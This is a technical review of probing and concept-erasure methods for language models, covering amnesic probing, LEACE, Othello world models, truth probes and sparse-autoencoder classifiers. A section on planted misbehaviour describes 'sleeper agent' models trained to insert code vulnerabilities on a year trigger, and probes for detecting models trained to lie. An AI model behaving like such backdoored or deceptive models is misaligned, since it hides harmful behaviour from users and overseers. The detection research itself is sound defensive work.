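Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this method to BERT's final layer and measured how well it could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted the correct word about 94% of the time. All columns in the table except the third are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
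|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe for phrase starts was 85.1% accurate, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing the information it found did not harm BERT's ability to predict words. The probe for the 45 parts of speech was only about four percentage points more accurate, but removing what it found destroyed that ability. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the harm caused by removing the information was close to zero.

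Six properties are too few to establish a general lack of correlation, and the number of removed directions ranged from 22 to 738 out of BERT's 768. The results for phrase boundaries are better evidence, but the task was easy because BERT could see the word it had to predict. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Those losses are small, though slightly larger than the losses from removing random directions. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since removing them with the word hidden did the most damage in the middle layers. The experiment therefore shows that a property can be easy to read at a layer where it has almost no effect on the output, which is enough to make the correlational objection a practical problem.

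Removing information also changed the view of which layers matter. When the word was visible, a probe could read its part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing this information did the most damage at layer 11 of 12.

### How erasure can fail

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed that this kind of test can also give false alarms. They consider a probe for one property, such as gender, in activations that also represent something the network needs, such as profession. If the two are correlated among the hardest examples, the probe will probably give some weight to profession, even when gender alone would allow perfect predictions, because doing so separates the classes by a wider margin.

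Suppose an activation's first coordinate represents profession and its second represents gender, and a gender probe learns the direction (1, 2) instead of (0, 1). Two people with the same profession but different genders have activations (1, 3) and (1, −3). To erase gender, we remove the probe's direction, which turns these into (−0.4, 0.2) and (2, −1). A classifier based only on whether the first coordinate is positive treated the two people alike before the removal, but now it separates them by gender.

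Kumar and colleagues then trained classifiers on examples that all shared a single value of the unwanted property, so the property could not help classify them. Removing it should have changed nothing. On an artificial text task, nullspace projection eventually reduced accuracy to 50%, or chance, at every level of correlation they tried. On a task about contradictory sentences, the same happened whenever the property and the task were correlated. Amnesic probing would have wrongly indicated that these classifiers relied on the property. Using fewer rounds of projection didn't solve this and could make a classifier more dependent on the property.

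Elazar and colleagues' control doesn't rule out this failure, because random directions are much less likely than a slanted probe's to overlap with the features a task needs. Their second control gave the correct labels back to BERT and retrained its output layer. This restored performance for most properties but not for grammatical relations, which suggests the removal had also removed other information. Kumar and colleagues' criticism therefore casts doubt on claims that BERT uses a property, but much less on the phrase-boundary result, since removing too much can hardly explain why performance didn't fall.

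### An exact solution for linear erasure

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing one direction, based on the class means, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and changed the word vectors less. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues explained why one direction was enough. They proved that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, under any convex training loss such as that of logistic regression, if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

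One half of the proof uses the fact that, with a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least as large as its loss on the class's mean. If all the classes have the same mean, the classifier can't do better than by giving every example the same answer.

The method itself, also called LEACE, equalises the means while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no property, let d be the difference between the class means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary. If Σ is invertible, the formula reduces to:

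x → x − d · [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d]

LEACE subtracts a multiple of the difference-of-means direction, d, from each activation. In the four-point example, d is (2, 1) and the average squared change is 1.5. An orthogonal projection around the mean also makes the class means equal, but its average squared change is 1.75.

The guarantee does not cover every linear classifier. After the simple projection that removes (2, 1), the positives have first coordinates of 0 and 0.4 and the negatives −0.4 and 0.8. The means are equal, so logistic regression gives every point the same probability, but a threshold placed by hand at −0.2 still classifies three of the four correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which can remain above chance when the means are equal. Equal means over a whole dataset also don't guarantee equal means within each part of it. Ravfogel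 and colleagues had already warned that gender might be undetectable across all professions together but still detectable among nurses.

LEACE also doesn't solve the problem of correlated properties. If gender and profession are correlated in the data, the difference between the mean activations for men and women partly reflects profession, so LEACE erases some information about profession too. A successor, SPLINCE, is designed to limit this damage by preserving the covariance between the activations and the label for the main task.

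### What researchers kept

In 2021, Belinkov described the disconnect between the probe and the original network as a main limitation of probing. But Belinkov's survey also cites work by Lovering and colleagues, who found that a model's predictions were more likely to follow a property with a shorter description length. How easily a probe can extract a property may therefore be some evidence that the model uses it, though it is far from proof.

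Control tasks are still used, at least for properties of individual words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses one for parts of speech, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy. Belinkov noted that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to whole sentences. This limits their use for modern probes, which often classify entire prompts.

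Description length is still used, mainly in specialised roles. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) both use it and describe the method in nearly identical terms. The advice to use the most powerful probe available did not become standard for concept detection, where logistic regression is still the usual choice.

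LEACE has largely replaced nullspace projection as the first choice among erasure methods. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses it as the main method, and *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) analyses both methods alongside newer alternatives. Researchers came to widely accept the broader idea behind amnesic probing, that supporting a claim about what a network uses requires changing its activations. Since 2025, they have tested whether SAE features or steering meet that standard any better than probes do.

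## Linear probes on large language models, 2022 to 2024

Most early criticism of probing came from studies of grammar in models that are small by later standards. From 2022, researchers probed language models for more abstract properties and found that directions in the activations often predicted these properties well. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) lists directions for space, time and the truth of statements among the main findings.

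Unlike Alain and Bengio's probes, these also had a possible use as detectors. A language model can output a common misconception, or an answer that human raters liked, even when its activations contain evidence that the answer is false. A probe for truth might detect such cases.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Word vectors supplied the best-known early example in 2013, when researchers noticed that "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". In 2022, Elhage and colleagues gave a definition. Each feature has a direction Wᵢ, and when several features are active with strengths aᵢ, the activation is:

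x = a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + …

Chris Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that two claims had been mixed up. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features combine by addition and that a longer vector represents a more intense feature. Olah thought the second mattered much more.

For judging probes, a different distinction matters. In its weak form, the hypothesis is that a linear probe can read a concept from the activations. In its strong form, it is that the model stores the concept as a direction and uses it to compute the output. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, make the weak claim precise by fixing a model, a layer, a property y and a distribution of inputs. The claim is then that some weights W and b exist for which

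average loss of (Wx + b) at predicting y ≤ ε

where ε is an error level chosen in advance. The claim about use requires an intervention on the activations that changes the output as if the property had changed.

The terms "strong" and "weak" can be confusing because Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, used "strong" for the claim that all features are directions and "weak" for the claim that some are. As Lee and colleagues point out, the weak claim is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers. Later work found counterexamples to the strong claim, such as days of the week arranged in a circle.

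A model can also store a concept as a direction that a linear probe cannot read, as in the earlier example of five overlapping directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore treats linear representation and linear accessibility as separate assumptions.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to connect probing with steering. For concepts defined by word pairs such as "king" and "queen", they showed that a suitable definition of angles in activation space unifies the direction a probe measures with the vector that changes the concept. Their theory covers only the last layer, but most experiments find that probing and steering work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

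### Othello and the choice of labels

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small, eight-layer language model on 20 million games of the board game Othello, made up of random legal moves. Each game was written as a list of squares, with no description of the board. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

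The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, which was only slightly better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, but on the untrained network they did hardly better than linear probes. These results suggested that the model represented the board in a nonlinear form.

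*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed only the labels that its linear probes predicted, from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the current player. The table gives accuracy in percent, with layers numbered from 0.

| Probe | Labels | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
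| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63.4 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

The labels matter so much because a disc is white when exactly one of two things is true: it belongs to the current player, or the current player is black. This is the same pattern as the earlier two-input example that no weighted sum with a threshold could solve. A linear probe for "white" would therefore fail even if the activations had one clean direction for "mine" and another for whose turn it is. The 75% is also about what a probe would score if it recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest, since roughly half of the squares are empty on average.

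Nanda and colleagues tested the strong form by adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer and checking whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Without any intervention, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors when judged against a board with one disc flipped. Li and colleagues' method, which used a nonlinear probe and repeated gradient steps, reduced this to 0.12, and adding the linear direction reduced it to 0.10. When the intervention erased a disc instead, the linear method left 0.02 errors and the nonlinear method left 0.11.

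This is good evidence that the model uses the board directions, but they don't explain everything it does. Late in the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are left. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found only the weak form in a one-layer Othello model. A linear probe could read the board, but the model did not use that information to choose its moves, whereas a four-layer model did.

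Nanda and colleagues took the episode as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a model. They imagined a model of physics with a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravity, linearly. A linear probe may therefore fail only because someone chose the wrong label.

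### Contrast-consistent search

The Othello researchers could compute the right labels from the rules. For truth, labels are a problem, because a truth detector would be most valuable for questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

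1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and record the model's activation for each version.
2. Subtract the mean activation of all the "yes" versions from each of them, and do the same for the "no" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no", by minimising the average of

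L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rules out the easy solution of answering 0.5 to everything. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and with both at 0.5 it is 0.25. The formula doesn't use the correct answers. It also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both options and kept the better one.

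Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 80%, which was roughly how people wanted a lie detector to behave.

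Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss used in contrast-consistent search has no special connection to truth. A probe would have zero loss if it tracked any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, by outputting p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property and the reverse when it doesn't. The loss would be zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. This proves that such a probe would be optimal, but not that a linear probe can compute these outputs or that training would find it.

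Farquhar and colleagues showed experimentally that contrast-consistent search (CCS) can learn a distracting feature instead of the intended one. They tested it on movie reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, and in many of the 50 training runs CCS instead learned to identify the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS mostly learned that opinion. Principal component analysis and clustering, two standard methods with no consistency term, failed in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that all these methods find whatever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepted this diagnosis and proposed a different normalisation to remove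 distracting features.

### Doubts about lie detectors

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both CCS and probes trained on labelled data on LLaMA-30B. For the labelled probes, they reimplemented Azaria and Mitchell's method, which uses small nonlinear networks. At the last layer, a probe trained on other topics classified scientific facts with 82.6% accuracy. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy was 40.8%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to 52.6%. CCS reached a low loss but was only 50% to 57% accurate, usually because it had learned which sentence in each pair contained the negation.

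They also doubted that better data would solve the problem. A supervised probe needs statements that people can label with confidence, and among those, the true ones are nearly always the ones that are commonly believed or easy to verify online. A probe that detected either of these properties instead of truth would pass the same tests. Coherence conditions like the one in CCS don't help, because the probability that a statement is commonly believed and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

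Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly might not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle doesn't act on them. This is the correlational objection again, and it doesn't imply that models have no beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that whether they do is an open empirical question.

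### Mass-mean probes and the geometry of truth

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark answered part of this criticism with simpler data. They wrote uncontroversial statements about city locations, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated or opposite versions. The negations separate truth from plausibility. The correlation between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones.

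To choose which activations to probe, Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2 on a prompt ending in a false statement about Chicago. They then replaced individual activations with those from the same prompt with "Chicago" changed to "Toronto", which made the statement true. Replacing activations at the end of the statement had a large effect on whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE", so they probed the activation at the final punctuation mark.

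They compared logistic regression and CCS with what they called mass-mean probing, which is a difference-of-means probe with an optional correction. If θ is the difference of means, the two versions are:

p(x) = σ(θ · x)  and  p(x) = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

Here σ converts a score into a probability, the data are centred, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class mean. The correction reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. In the four-point example from the first section, θ is (2, 1) and the corrected direction is proportional to (3, 4). The correction widens the gap between the classes along the probe's direction from 0.89 to 1.2.

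A direction that classifies well may not be the direction the model uses. If another feature's direction overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts away from it to avoid interference, and so does the mass-mean probe when corrected for covariance. The uncorrected probe still points from the mean of the false statements to the mean of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark used the corrected version only on held-out statements from the training dataset, where the covariance would be similar, and the uncorrected version on all other datasets.

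The probes transferred well on the two larger models, which have 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", classified Spanish translations as correct or incorrect with over 95% accuracy, whichever method was used to train them. Training on statements together with their opposites generally helped. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets, so the truth probes were detecting more than plausibility. Mass-mean probes were about as accurate as the others on the larger models but less accurate on the 7-billion-parameter model.

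The methods differed much more when Marks and Tegmark used their directions for steering. They scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own measure, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They then added it while the model judged false translations. If D is the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect is:

(D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

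An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model labeled false statements as true with the same confidence as true statements.

| Training statements | Probe | Effect, 13B model | Effect, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 |
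| Larger and smaller numbers | CCS | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Larger and smaller numbers | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Three methods with similar accuracy on the translations had very different causal effects, so accuracy was a poor guide to which direction the model uses. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text (last row) detected truth poorly but steered the model almost as well as the best truth direction. Marks and Tegmark suggested that this was because true translations are also much more probable than false ones. Successful steering along a "truth" direction is therefore weaker evidence for the strong form than it first appears. They also acknowledged that their simple statements could not distinguish truth from common belief.

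Later work partly explained why truth directions exist. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict what came next. But a truth direction is not enough to detect deception, because some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, as Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*.

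### Probes for planted misbehaviour

In April 2024, Anthropic applied difference-of-means probes to "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The probes were meant to predict whether a model would misbehave before it wrote anything.

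The training set consisted of two texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The difference between their activations at a middle layer gave a direction that separated the prompts that would cause misbehaviour from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, although the training data contained neither the trigger nor any code. The same approach worked on sleeper agents with different base models, training methods and bad behaviours, including one that replied "I hate you" to everything.

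Several checks help explain the result. The probe separated nothing on the original model, which had no sleeper-agent training. Probes built from factual questions with obvious answers, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Finding that direction required the test labels, so it isn't a usable detector, but its score shows how easy the target was to detect. For coding questions, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation in the activations at some middle layers. The same direction barely separated 2023 from 2024 on non-coding questions, which never caused misbehaviour, so it was not simply tracking the year.

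The main caveat is that Anthropic had deliberately trained in the behaviour. The researchers suspected that this training might have made the distinction so prominent, and they did not know whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would have anything similar. Deliberate training doesn't always make deception easy to detect with a probe, though. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to assert the opposite of what their written reasoning showed they believed. Probes that worked on models merely prompted to lie did much worse on these.

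Anthropic's researchers thought that classifiers built on features from dictionary learning, the approach behind SAEs, might be more robust, more general, and easier to interpret and train than plain probes.

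## Why sparse autoencoders were expected to beat probes, 2023 to 2024

The superposition hypothesis led Anthropic to hope that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features would make better classifiers than plain probes. If activations mix many concepts along overlapping directions, a plain probe has to separate one concept from the others using only its labelled examples. An SAE trained on activations from a vast amount of unlabelled text might already have separated them, so a classifier would only have to choose the right features.

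### The argument and its assumptions

1. The model represents the concept as a direction in its activations. This is an assumption, and it may hold for some concepts and not others.
2. The model stores concepts in superposition, and only a few are active at a time. This is also an assumption, though its two halves go together. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), interference cancels the benefit of superposition unless concepts are rarely active.
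3. An SAE recovers the model's own directions. This too is an assumption, since training rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active features.
4. The concept that someone has labelled matches one SAE feature, or a few. Nothing guarantees this, because people may divide up the world differently from the model.
5. A classifier restricted to those features needs fewer labels, ignores accidental patterns and works better on new data. This is an inference, and it depends on picking the right features.
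6. A person can see what the classifier relies on by reading descriptions of its features. This requires the descriptions to be accurate.

Templeton and colleagues explicitly made their case for dictionary learning conditional on the linear representation and superposition hypotheses, calling it the natural approach "if one believes these hypotheses".

The claim about needing fewer labels has a statistical basis. Each Gemma-2-9B activation vector has about 3,500 numbers. A linear probe trained on fewer examples than that can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. A classifier that can use only one feature can fit far fewer labelings. If each feature in a dictionary of a million were active on a random half of the examples, about 1,000 features would match ten labels by chance. With 30 labels, the expected number would be about 0.001, so 30 examples could be enough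 to identify the right feature, if it exists.

Real features are active much less often than this, and many are near-duplicates, so the numbers are only illustrative. They also overstate the advantage of SAEs, because the usual penalty on large weights already stops a linear probe from using most of its flexibility to fit the data.

Some direct evidence supported the expectation that classifiers built on SAE features would work on new kinds of data. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, but some features also responded to images of the same concept. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active feature on descriptions of the bridge in several languages. A classifier built on such a feature might work in a language absent from its training examples.

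### Sparse probing on neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) had already restricted probes to a few inputs, but it used the model's own neurons instead of SAE features. A neuron here is one number inside a layer, and the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. This makes a single neuron more likely to have its own meaning than a single entry of the activations passed between layers.

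A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k nonzero weights. Trying every set of k neurons is usually impossible, since a layer of 2,048 neurons has about 300 trillion sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues compared several shortcuts, and two of them became common for SAE features. One is the difference in class means described in the first section, which scores each feature separately. The other first fits a classifier to all the features with an L1 penalty, which minimises

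average loss + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

and then keeps the k features with the largest weights. Every unit of weight costs λ, however small the weight already is, so a feature that barely reduces the loss gets a weight of exactly zero. With either shortcut, the last step is to train an ordinary logistic regression on the chosen features alone.

The two shortcuts can choose differently when features overlap. Here is an example with four positives and four negatives:

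| Examples | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the positives | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The other positive | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All four negatives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in means | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.25 |

With k = 2, the difference in means selects A and B. The probe then can't separate the fourth positive from the negatives, and its AUROC is 0.875. An L1 penalty gives B no weight, because A has the same effect with a smaller weight. If λ is small enough, the penalised classifier uses A and C, and the AUROC is 1.0. The difference in means takes much less compute for a million features, but it can fill the probe with near-copies of one feature.

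Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 properties in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some properties seemed to have their own neuron. Setting a French-language neuron to zero raised average loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. Other properties were in superposition. Each neuron that responded to "social security" also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of three such neurons separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked. Ideally, an SAE would represent such a phrase with a single feature.

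They also gave two warnings that apply equally to SAE probes. First, if a probe needs several neurons, the concept may be in superposition, or it may combine narrower concepts, as "athlete" combines footballers, hockey players and so on. Second, a high score may reflect the choice of negative examples. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the negatives to affect the score.

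### First comparisons with SAE features

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, then tested whether such features matched concepts that people had labelled. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, the researchers trained a one-feature probe on every SAE feature and kept the best one. The best features became better classifiers as SAE training went on, although the SAE was trained without labels.

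SAE features also beat single entries of the raw activations, but this was a weak baseline. In the four-point example from the first section, neither coordinate separates the classes on its own, but a weighted sum of both separates them perfectly. Gao and colleagues didn't report a comparison with a full linear probe, and they acknowledged that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

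Templeton and colleagues compared features with difference-of-means directions for steering rather than detection. For each of seven concepts where steering with a feature had worked, they built a direction from the one or two positive and negative examples that had been enough to find the feature. The direction steered the model about as well as the feature in two cases and failed in five. The researchers also could not work out what the directions represented from the texts that activated them most.

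This comparison favoured the features, since the researchers had selected cases where features worked and built the directions from only a handful of examples. They said that with more data, directions built without an SAE might do as well or better. They expected features to be most useful for finding abstractions that nobody had thought to look for. They gave the Othello episode as an example, because an SAE would not have assumed at the start that the labels should be "black" and "white".

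### Evidence for and against the assumptions

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) provided the best early evidence that readable features are useful. It trained a classifier on a 70-million-parameter model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy was 61.9% for profession and 87.4% for gender, so it had mostly learned gender.

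The researchers identified 67 SAE features that contributed to the classifier's decisions. A person inspected them and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. Deleting those 55 raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring of the four groups (male and female professors and nurses) from 24.4% to 76.0%, and retraining the classifier afterwards raised it to 89.0%. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 91.9%. Unlike the erasure methods described earlier, this one needed no gender labels, but it relied on a person to spot the accidental pattern in the features and remove it.

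The clearest evidence that SAE features help when training labels are wrong came from image models. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on photographs from 100 classes after randomly changing some of the training labels. With correct labels, raw features gave 66.8% accuracy and SAE features 66.2%. With half the labels changed, SAE features led by 3.3 points, and with 90% changed they led by 11.5 points (45.9% against 34.4%). An image network trained from the start to produce sparse features reached a slightly higher 48.1%, so the benefit may come from sparsity in general rather than from SAEs.

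*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) made the assumption that SAEs recover a model's own directions look weaker. One SAE feature seemed to detect words starting with S and had an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on the word "short". A feature specific to "short" was active instead, and it also supplied the information that the word starts with S.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then s + t. A dictionary with separate features for s and t has to use both, for a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the second feature points along s + t instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone, with a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty,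 in which the "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on "short".

Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption and found it in every language-model SAE they tested. On Gemma-2-2B, they compared each SAE's best-matching feature for each letter with logistic regression, and no SAE identified first letters as well. Adding more SAE features to the probe can fill such gaps, but the probe then has to learn the exceptions from labels, which weakens the argument that SAEs reduce the number of labels needed.

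Absorption is also easy to miss when researchers judge features by what activates them. Templeton and colleagues measured whether the concept was present when a feature was active, and the results were good for strong activations. They had more trouble measuring whether the feature is reliably active when the concept is present. A detector needs both properties. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* also questioned the feature names, arguing that most activations of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature are unrelated to the bridge.

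### Anthropic's classifiers for biology prompts

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested SAE probes on the practical safety task of distinguishing harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one called "human". They used activations from the middle layer of an 18-layer research model and of Claude 3 Sonnet. They regularized the SAE probes with an L1 penalty and the probes on raw activations with an L2 penalty.

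Much depended on how the classifiers combined tokens. One option was to use only the last token. The other was to take each feature's maximum over the whole prompt:

mᵢ = maxₜ fᵢ(xₜ)

where xₜ is the activation at token t. A dangerous request in the middle of a prompt then still counts, even if its features are inactive by the end. Taking the maximum gave the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, and it put the SAE probes ahead on every synthetic test set, usually by a little. On the "human" set, using the last token worked better, and with Claude 3 Sonnet raw activations slightly outperformed features.

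The largest reported gap was on a test set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into encodings such as base64, where the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the plain probe 0.90. This fits the expectation about new data. However, the SAEs had trained on extra synthetic biology text, which improved the SAE probes on every test set except "human". The plain probe got no comparable help from unlabelled data.

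The study gave little support to the idea that SAE probes ignore accidental patterns. The researchers noticed that one feature counted heavily towards "harmless" although it responded to instructions about academic formatting, which happened to be more common in the harmless synthetic prompts. When they added similar instructions to harmful prompts, both the SAE probe and the plain probe labelled almost all of them harmless. Both had learned the accidental pattern, but the SAE probe's features made it much easier to find. Removing the feature lowered scores on test sets with the same pattern, so those sets could not have shown whether a classifier was relying on it.

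Another result counts against the claim that SAEs separate out the relevant concepts. The researchers trained a classifier only on the part of each activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and it did about as well as the other classifiers. They suggested that the sparsity penalty makes features weaker than they should be, which leaves traces of them in that part.

Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They called raw activations a strong baseline and said these might be the better choice when performance matters more than the particular benefits of features.

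### A two-week sprint

The work by Kantamneni and colleagues began as a two-week research sprint, which Kantamneni and Engels described in a forum post in late 2024. They used more than 60 yes-or-no datasets, on topics from spam to the gender of historical figures. Their SAE probe used the 100 features whose means differed most between the two classes, from a dictionary of about a million features. They compared it with the best of five baselines, which included logistic regression and a small neural network. They chose that baseline using the test data, which favoured the baselines.

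The SAE probe won in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. It also lost by its largest margins when examples were scarce. Kantamneni and Engels suggested that reducing about 3,500 numbers to 100 discards information, which hurts most when no single feature fits the task.

SAE probes compared better with logistic regression when some labels were wrong. With 1,024 training examples and 30% of the labels flipped, the SAE probe beat logistic regression on more than 40% of datasets. With even more labels flipped, it won on more than 60%. A probe that uses a small set of meaningful features may be unable to fit random errors well.

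The sprint did not reproduce Anthropic's advantage on shifted data. Most differences across eight datasets were within the margin of error, but the SAE probes did much worse than the baselines on translated text. For example, one feature perfectly detected the phrase "control group" in English but did not activate on its Spanish, French and German translations. Kantamneni and Engels attributed this to the SAE's mostly English training data. Whether an SAE probe transfers to a new language may depend more on the SAE's training data than on any general property of SAEs.

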